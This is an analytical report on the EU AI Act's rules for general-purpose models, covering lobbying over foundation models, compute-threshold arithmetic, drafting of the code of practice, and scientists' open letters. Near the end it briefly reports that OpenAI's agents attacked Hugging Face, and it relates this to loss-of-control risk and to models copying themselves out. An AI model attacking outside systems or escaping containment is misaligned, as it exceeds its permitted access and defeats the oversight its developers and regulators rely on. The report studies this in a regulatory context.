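Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and sought a tiered compromise, with transparency requirements for every foundation model and stricter requirements for the most capable. By the end of October, negotiators seemed close to agreement. But at a Council working group meeting on 9 November, some governments opposed any rules for foundation models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

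The next day, Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting because Spain no longer had a clear mandate, Table.Media reported. Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he would have put the Act's chances that day at "maybe 0% or 10%".

On 18 November 2023, Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. Each developer would have to publish a model card describing the model's capabilities, its limits, and the results of studies on bias and security. A new governance body might check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it.

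The paper proposed no sanctions at first. Governments could create penalties later, but only after an observation period, repeated uncorrected breaches and an impact assessment. Even then, the paper mentioned penalties only for breaking the transparency requirements, so a developer that honestly described a dangerous model on its model card would have faced little risk of being penalised.

The governments also opposed a two-tier system, although its stricter rules for the largest models would have fallen mainly on American companies. According to Verdict, they thought customers might trust smaller European developers less if those developers faced lighter rules. Table.Media reported that the main German and French industry federations had written to the negotiators a few days earlier to oppose tiers.

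Under the proposal, for example, the Act would cover the ChatGPT application but not GPT-4, the model underneath it (Meyer, 2023, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*). Voss replied that MEPs could not accept this, and that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover the transparency and cybersecurity that Parliament was asking for.

On 27 November another technical meeting ended without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The final trilogue was due on 6 December, and elections in June 2024 would bring in a new Parliament and a new Commission. If the talks dragged on, the whole Act might fail, including the parts no longer in dispute.

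### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cédric O

Mistral, a French start-up founded in April 2023, had 22 employees that year. About two months after it was founded, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for AI, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). One of its co-founders, Cédric O, was Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until 2022 and said in New York while in office that "we need more regulation." He led Mistral's lobbying and helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies claimed that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

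Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues, and some French senators criticised the apparent conflict of interest. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told O on X that former ministers should stay out of politics related to their old portfolio.

SAP and Bosch helped fund the German start-up Aleph Alpha. Between June and November 2023, the company had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's summer retreat. Documents that LobbyControl obtained show that the company wanted the law to regulate applications but not models, which became the German position.

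Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two start-ups "tipped the scales". Its best evidence comes from Stanislas Polu, a founder of another French company, Dust. After a dinner at the Élysée with Macron and Mistral, Polu wrote that he had said something one week and heard the state announce a policy based on it the next. This is unusually direct testimony about influence, though Polu did not say which policy he meant. The evidence from Germany is weaker. The German start-up had access to the government and the two made similar arguments, but the government already wanted a national champion.

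American companies had fought the rules for longer. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes years of pressure from these companies and a late intervention by the US government. By the end of the talks, the companies could keep quieter. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the negotiations had noticed this and thought Mistral had done the "dirty work" for the American companies.

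In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in the company. Green MEPs asked the Commission whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The timing was awkward for Mistral, which had campaigned for European sovereignty, but it does not prove that the two companies had coordinated their lobbying. Both had an interest in lighter rules whether or not they were already discussing a deal.

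### Should the law reach the model itself?

The case for regulating only uses is that one model can summarise a novel for a student and suggest a drug dose to a doctor, and only the second use needs scrutiny. A developer cannot foresee thousands of such uses, but a hospital knows its patients and can decide who checks the answer. A law about dangerous uses also covers a harmful system whatever technology it contains. "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology," Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said in remarks reported by The Decoder.

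Opponents could add that in 2023 there was no agreed way to test a foundation model. The three governments did not want to put untested standards into a law that might take years to amend. *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argued that a category of "high-impact" models could not be measured and would soon be out of date.

The rules would also cost a small developer proportionately more than a large one. Ten compliance staff would be a negligible share of Google's workforce but nearly half of Mistral's. If the cost drove European developers out of business, Europe would depend entirely on foreign models, and its governments would have less control over the technology. By DIGITALEUROPE's count, barely 3 per cent of the world's AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars, came from the EU.

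Supporters of rules for foundation models replied that only the developer chooses the training data, examines the model before release and can change it. An Italian firm that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-4, for example, can test the tool on sample applications and filter some of the results, but it cannot inspect OpenAI's training data or retrain the model. If the model is biased against certain applicants, a hundred firms might each pay to discover the same flaw, and none could fix it in the model itself.

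The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* also gives examples that a law regulating uses of AI would handle badly, such as a model that explains how to write malware or spread a pathogen. A criminal who asks for this help won't carry out a risk assessment, and there may be no company between the criminal and the model's developer to regulate. The institute rejected the argument that a model is like a hammer, whose maker can't prevent somebody from hitting people with it, and likened that argument to the slogan "guns don't kill people."

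On start-ups, it argued that Europe has far more companies building on models than making them. The European Digital SME Alliance, speaking for 45,000 businesses, had objected to leaving the regulatory burden on the companies that build on models. On codes of conduct, X had already left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, and the Commission could not stop it. Model cards had existed since 2019, and developers wrote their own.

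The argument for regulating uses is strong for harms that depend on context, such as an unfair loan decision, but much weaker for dangerous abilities that a model has before anyone deploys it. A law can cover both. The worry about start-ups was also reasonable, but it was a reason to exempt small models from the most expensive duties, as a tiered system does. The three governments undermined this argument, their best one, by also rejecting tiers.

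### The campaign against an exemption

ControlAI joined the dispute in November, a few weeks after the Bletchley summit, and commissioned a YouGov poll in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Euronews (2023) reported that more than two-thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models and over 80 per cent wanted developers to be legally liable. ControlAI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* records that more than two-thirds of respondents in each country wanted governments to be able to disable a powerful system that proved dangerous. Euronews also reported a letter from AI experts opposing self-regulation.

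These results showed that ministers would not have had public support for exempting the models. But few respondents probably had firm views on whether a law should regulate GPT-4 separately from ChatGPT, which was the question the negotiators had to settle.

### What did the negotiators agree?

Shortly before the final talks, the Commission offered a text that dropped the term "foundation model" and imposed documentation requirements and official monitoring on developers of especially powerful "general-purpose AI models". Meyer called it "weak sauce" compared with what Parliament wanted. But the text gave both sides a starting point, and they reached a deal on 8 December after about 36 hours of talks.

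The duties in the final Act depend on the kind of model. A developer that breaks them can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
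| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption helps small companies that give their models away. It does not cover the most powerful models, because a developer cannot withdraw a model once it has been published.

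### Working out the threshold

To estimate whether a model will exceed the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a developer needs the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (the words and parts of words in the training data).

For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. The total is therefore:

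compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta released models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters in 2024, after the negotiators had agreed on the threshold. It trained both on about 15 trillion tokens.

| | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Calculation | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) |
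| Estimated compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Compared with the threshold | 63 per cent of it | Nearly four times as much |
| Tokens at which the model would reach it | About 24 trillion | About 4 trillion |

The smaller model falls below the threshold, but Meta could have pushed it over by training it on more data, without adding parameters. The larger model is well above the threshold, so publishing its parameters would not exempt Meta from the extra duties.

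A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is exceptionally safe for its size, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because it has very many business users, and can change the threshold. These powers partly meet the objection that nobody can measure whether a model is "high-impact", because officials can start with compute, which is measurable, and use their judgment when it is a poor guide to impact.

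In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory thought GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold. Mistral's published models were far below the threshold when the negotiators reached their deal.

### Who got what they wanted?

| Side | Demand | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Duties on developers, with outside assessment before sale | Duties on developers, but no compulsory outside assessment |
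| European Parliament | Risk reduction and expert testing for every foundation model | Documentation for most models; testing and risk reduction only for systemic risk |
| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct and model cards, no tiers, no sanctions at first | Binding duties, two tiers and fines, with a voluntary code to help companies comply |
| Mistral and Aleph Alpha | Regulation of applications only | Light duties for models of the size they then made |
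| OpenAI | No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose systems | No such label, but the full systemic-risk duties for GPT-4 |
| Stability AI | Relief for open models | Relief from documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| ControlAI | No exemption for foundation models | No general exemption |

The three governments lost nearly every point on paper, but the companies they had defended were content. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder, found the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis was also satisfied, crediting late improvements. Corporate Europe Observatory called the deal a major victory for Big Tech because it dropped most of Parliament's binding obligations. That assessment is fair for ordinary models, which face little beyond paperwork, but it understates the rules for the largest ones, which made testing and incident reporting legal duties.

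The European champions that ministers had hoped to protect did not emerge under the Act. By January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), well-funded German and British start-ups had faltered or stopped making major models, and Mistral was almost alone. The duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so compliance costs are unlikely to be the main reason the start-ups faltered.

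### Why did the three governments give way?

The December talks were private, so these governments' reasons for accepting the deal are partly guesswork. The text spared their start-ups the heaviest duties, and Parliament had refused self-regulation outright. If they had blocked the deal, they would also have been blamed for the failure of the EU's most prominent technology law, months before an election.

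More is known about the second decision, in early 2024, when governments had to approve the agreed text. France was still looking for allies to help reopen it. Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency, refused to delay the vote and offered the text as it stood. In Germany, Wissing's coalition partners wanted the law, and a Euractiv report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* described him as "isolated" in his opposition. According to the IAPP, he dropped that opposition on 30 January after a compromise within the government.

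That left France without enough votes. France and Italy together have about 28 per cent of the EU's population, too little to block a law, and Austria, which also had reservations, would have added only two percentage points. Italy had no leading start-up to defend and decided not to resist. All 27 ambassadors approved the Act on 2 February.

Agence Europe reported that the French finance ministry presented this as a success, saying "we have been heard". The definition of systemic risk had not changed since December. France got an accompanying declaration instead, and planned to watch closely when the Commission used its power to adjust the rules. It also offered to host the AI Office.

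ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists the defeat of the exemption among its achievements. The group helped publicise the dispute, but it offers no evidence that it changed a minister's mind. The MEPs had rejected the three-country paper within days of receiving it, before the poll came out, and the known reasons for Germany's change of position concern its coalition. The Future of Life Institute more plausibly had some influence. It had argued for developers' duties for two years, and Voss, who had used its ideas in 2022, was among the MEPs who refused to give up those duties.

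## Who shaped the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI?

The AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't explain how. The code of practice for general-purpose AI supplies a method. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, while companies, campaigners, MEPs and the US government tried to influence them. Companies won most of the argument over discrimination and what they must publish, but did much worse on independent testing, where the final rules are stricter than those in the December 2024 draft.

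### What does signing do?

The duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, long before any technical standard could be ready, so the legislators provided for a code to use in the meantime.

Signing the code is voluntary, although the Act's duties bind every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. A company that signs can show compliance by following the code, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that does not sign must prove compliance another way. It may also attract closer scrutiny, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

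Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, pointed out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the Act. But the Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

Because the code was voluntary, the companies had a strong bargaining position. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," a civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory during the drafting. The experts therefore had to write a code that met the Act's requirements but that Google and OpenAI would still accept.

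### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Office chose the experts who chaired the four working groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP, chaired the one on governance inside companies. Of the other two groups, one dealt with risk assessment and the other with transparency and copyright. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office selected the chairs partly for their independence, which included having no financial interests.

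More than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others took part. The initial consultation received 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts received 354 and 336. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, as Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records. The chairs missed the Act's deadline of 2 May and finished on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

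Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that 15 American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and the two groups' sources said these organisations never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

Everyone else took part only through working group meetings and crowded plenaries. Participants submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered. During meetings they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the March draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, said organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

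Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Other participants did outnumber developers, but developers could talk directly to the drafters, so they had little need of a majority in a plenary where nobody could speak. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain was more forgiving about the workshops. He saw them as part of a compromise, since the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all. Developers also knew which tests they could run, which gave the chairs a practical reason to meet them.

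The final stage of drafting is harder to defend. In a June 2025 opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. By then, other participants had sent their final written comments and could not respond to any new wording.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead firm, won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, when it was already working on the code. Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several large developers, and the think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Sources told the two groups that the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Christoph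 Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a problem from a democratic point of view.

The two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). They said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). The Commission had also not answered the investigators' questions before they published in April. Their evidence shows that the consultants had an opportunity to favour clients, but includes no example of a summary that distorted a comment.

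The chairs did not reply to the complaint point by point. In March they had written that they wanted the process to be "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". When they finished in July, they said that the safety chapter had required "difficult trade-offs" and that it incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts.

### Three disputes, draft by draft

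| Issue | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess | Cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; loss of human oversight; large-scale illegal discrimination | Discrimination moves to an optional list | The other four remain. Companies must also look for further risks, including risks to fundamental rights |
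| Outside testing before release | Required if the company cannot show that the model adds no risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it | Harder for companies to exempt themselves | Required unless the model is at least as safe as an accepted earlier one, or the company cannot find a qualified tester |
| Publication | The company's safety framework and a report on each model, or a similar document | Performance targets dropped, including one to publish within five days of release | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

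The safety part of the code also shrank, from 19 commitments in December to 16 in March and ten in July. The drafters merged some commitments, so the drop overstates how much they removed.

### Which risks must a company assess?

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) treated large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk that every signatory would have to assess. It gave the example of a model that many organisations use for important automated decisions, spreading the same bias through all of them. The draft put privacy violations and sexual images of children on a weaker list of "additional risks for consideration".

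Google and Microsoft also lobbied governments to move discrimination to the weaker list. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained the companies' papers and found that both had made the request in identical words. The March draft made this change, requiring signatories to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

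The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* reports that the drafters thought companies that build products on a general model should answer for products that infringe people's rights, because the model's developer cannot know about all its uses. Opponents of regulating foundation models had used much the same argument in 2023. The lobbying papers show what Google and Microsoft wanted and that they got it, but the drafters had their own reason and might have reached the same result without the lobbying.

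Rights groups protested immediately. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from several organisations, objected to making measures on fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary. CAIDP, an American research group on AI policy that belonged to three of the working groups, complained that developers could now choose whether to consider threats to democracy. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Others feared that the text would become even weaker if they left too.

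The most authoritative complaint came from people who had negotiated the Act. On 25 March, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) wrote in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* that voluntary assessment of these risks "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". They asked Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, to reject the code if necessary. The eight signatories were five sitting MEPs, two former MEPs and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the national governments in 2023.

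The negotiators accused the drafters of confusing two questions: whether a model is powerful or widely used enough to come under the systemic-risk rules, and what its developer must then assess. They argued that once a model comes under the rules, the developer must consider every kind of systemic risk in the Act's definition, which lists fundamental rights alongside public health and safety. In their view, a voluntary code could not narrow a definition that elected legislators had agreed on.

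The Act's definition of systemic risk partly supports the drafters, because it covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can also reject job applicants for the wrong reasons. But hundreds of employers might rely on the same leading model, and the Act allows the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its reach. The negotiators were right that the code could not leave out fundamental rights altogether, but their claim that a developer must always assess threats to those rights as a systemic risk is less convincing.

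The final text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), partly meets their objection. A signatory must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. It must also list other risks its model might pose, drawing on five categories that include fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic. The examples it must draw on include discrimination, privacy and sexual abuse images.

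Suppose a developer finds that its model is biased against older job applicants. It would have to put discrimination on its initial list, but could stop there if it concluded that the bias has nothing to do with advanced capabilities. The AI Office could ask for a record of that decision and challenge it. For rights groups, this is better than the optional list in March but worse than the duty briefly included in December.

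Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations for Parliament, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He added that developers had won so many concessions that they had "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

### Who tests the model?

The Act leaves testing to the developer, although Parliament had wanted independent experts involved. Campaigners used the code to bring them back.

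In response to the first draft, some participants demanded stricter requirements for outside testing, while others wanted to make it entirely voluntary. Developers pointed out that there were still few qualified testers. They also feared that compulsory testing would eventually mean they needed permission to release a model.

In December the drafters allowed a company with enough expertise of its own to avoid outside testing if it had "sufficient evidence" that its model posed no risks beyond those of models already on the EU market. They also made clear that a company could reject the testers' recommendations as long as it recorded the disagreement.

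The March draft made this exemption harder to use. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the change but thought the drafters had considerably diluted the safeguards as a whole since November. It also worried about weaker protection for whistleblowers. The chairs later urged the AI Office to set up a dedicated whistleblowing channel because existing law had gaps.

Under the final version, a company cannot avoid independent testing by citing its own expertise. Independent testers must evaluate the model unless it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model. To qualify, it must pose no materially different danger and score no higher on tests of either general or dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that make no material difference to the risk. A developer's new flagship model nearly always scores higher than the previous one on general tests, so the exemption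 should mostly help cheaper or smaller versions.

A company can also go ahead without outside testers if it has looked for them properly, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Testers must be financially and managerially independent of the company. They should get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 business days for most tests. By comparison, the Seoul commitments let companies decide when to consider outside evaluations.

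The rules on reference models have a weakness. Any model on the market before the code came out can serve as one, even if it never went through the code's full assessment. The company must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but it makes that judgment itself. The weakness matters less as new models move further ahead of those of early 2025.

### What does the public get to see?

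Signatories send the AI Office two main safety documents. A framework describes how the company manages systemic risk in general, and a model report applies that framework to a particular model. The dispute was over how much of these documents everyone else should see.

The first draft would have required a company's report to match the one it used for its own decisions. Respondents warned that legal departments might then insist on approving research into a model's dangers before it began. The drafters dropped the requirement and asked for the company's reasoning instead.

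The December draft still required signatories to publish their framework and model reports "at a minimum", with sensitive details removed. They could substitute a model card, and the drafters suggested a target of publishing within five days of release. This was already a concession to developers, who had said that publishing reports was overly burdensome and went beyond the Act.

Under the final code, companies have to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company is the first to judge whether a summary is necessary. It can also skip publishing a summary of the report if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted one.

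If the final code had applied when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company would have had to produce a full report for the AI Office before putting the model on the EU market. But journalists and campaigners might still have waited as long as they did, because the code sets no deadline for the public summary.

According to the IAPP, a group of MEPs including Benifei, Michael McNamara of Ireland and Axel Voss of Germany complained about last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker risk assessment. Benifei and McNamara nevertheless welcomed the finished code as a first step and urged every developer to sign it in full, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. They acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had put the drafters under considerable pressure. Developers had opposed publication since the first draft, and some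 reportedly had access to the text in the final weeks. They are therefore the most likely source of the late cuts, though the evidence is only circumstantial.

### Washington's objection

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, Euronews reported. Bloomberg, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, reported that American officials found the code too burdensome and pushed to pause implementation of the AI Act.

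They did not get the pause. The Commission published the code in July, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August. It is much harder to tell whether the letter changed the code, because American companies were already making the same complaint and the Commission had begun to reassure them before the letter arrived. At the Paris summit in February, Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden".

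Fortune (2025) reported that the Act's negotiators suspected the Commission of trying to please the Trump administration. The timing of the March draft fits their suspicion, but Google and Microsoft had given a more specific explanation for the change on discrimination.

### Who signed?

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Apple was invited to the developers' workshops but is not on the list. The leading Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it either.

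Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta had made the same complaint about the December draft, and months of concessions did not satisfy it. Google had also cast doubt on its participation but signed, possibly because of the drafters' concessions.

Meta still has to comply with the Act. Without the code, Meta must design its own method of meeting the duties and convince the AI Office that that method is good enough.

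xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It accepted the part that gives it the most work as a frontier developer and objected mainly to copyright, where it accused the drafters of overreach. By then the drafters had already weakened those rules considerably. A signatory's duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" on other people's datasets, for example, became in March a duty to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. A participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to outside testing was "nothing" compared with its resistance on copyright.

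### Is anyone checking?

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, but only for models released after the duties took effect a year earlier. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission said that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith.

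Officials can now demand documents from a developer, test its model, order the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines. They would normally begin with a request for information. The Act does not require them to announce these requests, so a company could be answering questions for months before outsiders heard about it.

Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. When the chairs finished the code, they called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to grow to 200. They recommended copying Britain's AI Security Institute, which paid well above normal government rates and sent recruiters to California. In October 2026, critics were still complaining about the office's resources.

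The chairs also worried about the number of models to supervise. They wrote the safety chapter for between five and 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add other criteria, so that a small staff would not have to spend time on models no longer near the frontier.

Outsiders have little evidence of whether signatories comply, partly because of how the dispute over publication ended. A published framework shows what a company has promised. The model report would show much more about whether the company kept that promise, but the public may see only a summary.

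It is difficult to judge from outside whether a company has complied with the code. Anthropic, a signatory, withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute in 2026, but this did not necessarily breach the code, because a company can choose any qualified independent tester.

OpenAI had also signed the code by the time its agents attacked Hugging Face. The code requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control, and its security measures include isolating models so they can't copy themselves out. The attack suggests that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, but the code doesn't guarantee that precautions will always work.

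OpenAI's duty to report the attack depends on whether it was a "serious incident", which the Act defines by its consequences, such as a death, serious harm to property or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in at a technology company might not qualify. OpenAI could still have to reassess its safety framework if the attack, even as a near miss, indicated that the risks were unacceptable. It would have to give the AI Office access to any updated framework within five business days of confirming it, but would not have to publish the full version.

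## Have scientists' open letters changed EU rules?

Scientists have written open letters to European leaders at every important stage of the EU's rulemaking on general-purpose AI, and some of what they asked for is now law. It is much harder to show that the letters caused this, because most of them defended a position that legislators already held, and executives and other scientists wrote letters asking for the opposite.

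### April 2023: an unusual alliance

Two months before the European Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act, a group led by the AI Now Institute published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief for EU legislators. The group asked for duties on the original developer "throughout the product cycle". The Mozilla Foundation, whose staff helped lead the work, counted 57 signatories, both people and institutions.

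Some of these people rarely sign the same document. Timnit Gebru and Abeba Birhane are known for research on discrimination and other present harms, while Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published its warning about extinction a month later. They could agree because the argument applies to both kinds of harm. Some of a model's faults come from its training data and design, which only the developer can inspect or change. For example, if a model has memorised people's phone numbers and medical documents, every product that other companies build on it will have the same problem.

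The group's most precise demand concerned a clause in the Council's text that let developers avoid their duties by ruling out high-risk uses in the instructions. The signatories compared this to privacy notices, which rarely tell users much about what happens to their data. The final Act does not let developers avoid the duties for general-purpose models this way. But the brief itself mentions reports that Parliament was already considering duties for the original developers.

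The signatories had less success on scope. They wanted a definition broad enough to cover statistical models that predict health risks from hospital data or help allocate welfare benefits. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model is much narrower.

On 17 April, within days of the brief, 12 MEPs published their own letter calling for rules on powerful general-purpose AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023). The timing suggests that the brief may have influenced the letter, but experts had also been warning that AI might become "dangerously powerful". In NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge*, Sarah Myers West, who helped to lead the brief, attributed some of the attention to ChatGPT.

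### Open models and worried executives

Open Future noted in *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) that the brief had no separate proposals for open-source AI. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes free training data, took up that subject in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, which research institutions, companies and developers co-signed. The signatories argued that people need open-source research to study large models and use them safely, so rules that stifled it could make AI more dangerous. According to Hahn's *Top researchers on the AI Act*, they also feared for Europe's security because they expected China, Russia and the United States to regulate less strictly.

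The Act does relieve most open models of some paperwork, but companies such as Stability AI were asking for the same relief.

The best-known letter against Parliament's text appeared on 30 June 2023, two weeks after the vote. More than 150 executives signed it, including the heads of Renault and Siemens (Shin, 2023, *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'*). They wrote to the Commission, the Council and the Parliament, objecting that the rules would cover foundation models "regardless of their use cases" (*Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission, the European Council*). They argued that this would burden companies with disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. They wanted a body of industry experts to oversee how the law worked in practice, rather than rigid compliance rules (The Decoder, 2023, *More than 150 European companies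 say EU AI Act is a bad idea*).

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed too. The Lincoln Daily News pointed out that he had shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed earlier calls for regulation. Ministers could therefore find a famous scientist to support either side.

ANSA (2024) reported that in September 2024 dozens of companies and researchers, including Meta, Spotify, Ericsson and Prada, also signed a joint letter asking EU regulators for quick, clear and consistent decisions on using European data to train AI.

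### November 2023: letters to three governments

Experts sent several letters in quick succession when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models regulate themselves. On 26 November, Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, and Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini wrote to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz on behalf of the AI4People Institute, a Brussels group that works on AI ethics. The institute's *Open Letter* (2023), which had 16 co-signatories, mostly professors, argued that self-regulation rewards companies that risk doing very little, at the expense of those that take their code of conduct seriously.

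They asked the three leaders to approve the Act "in its original form", presumably meaning the Act as it stood before the three governments objected. The Commission's original proposal had almost no rules for these models, so asking for that version would have been a mistake.

On the same day, Italian AI researchers appealed to their own government. *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi* (Giannotti, Pedreschi, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) had the support of nine associations and institutions and more than 100 individuals. The researchers asked Italy to "continue" working for clear rules on generative models, although it had signed the paper against such rules eight days earlier. Like the Future of Life Institute in 2022, they argued that without duties on developers, small Italian firms would have to answer for models they did not control.

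Two days later an international group that included Hinton and Bengio wrote to the German government, warning that people would see the Act as "a historic failure" if it did not cover foundation models (Bareis, 2023, *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*). One signatory, Wil van der Aalst of Aachen University, told the Dutch technology site Computable that a foundation model was like the base of a pizza and that the law could not leave it out. He worried that one model would dominate, as Google had in search. He is also chief scientist at Celonis, a software company, and companies that build on other people's models stood to gain from duties on developers.

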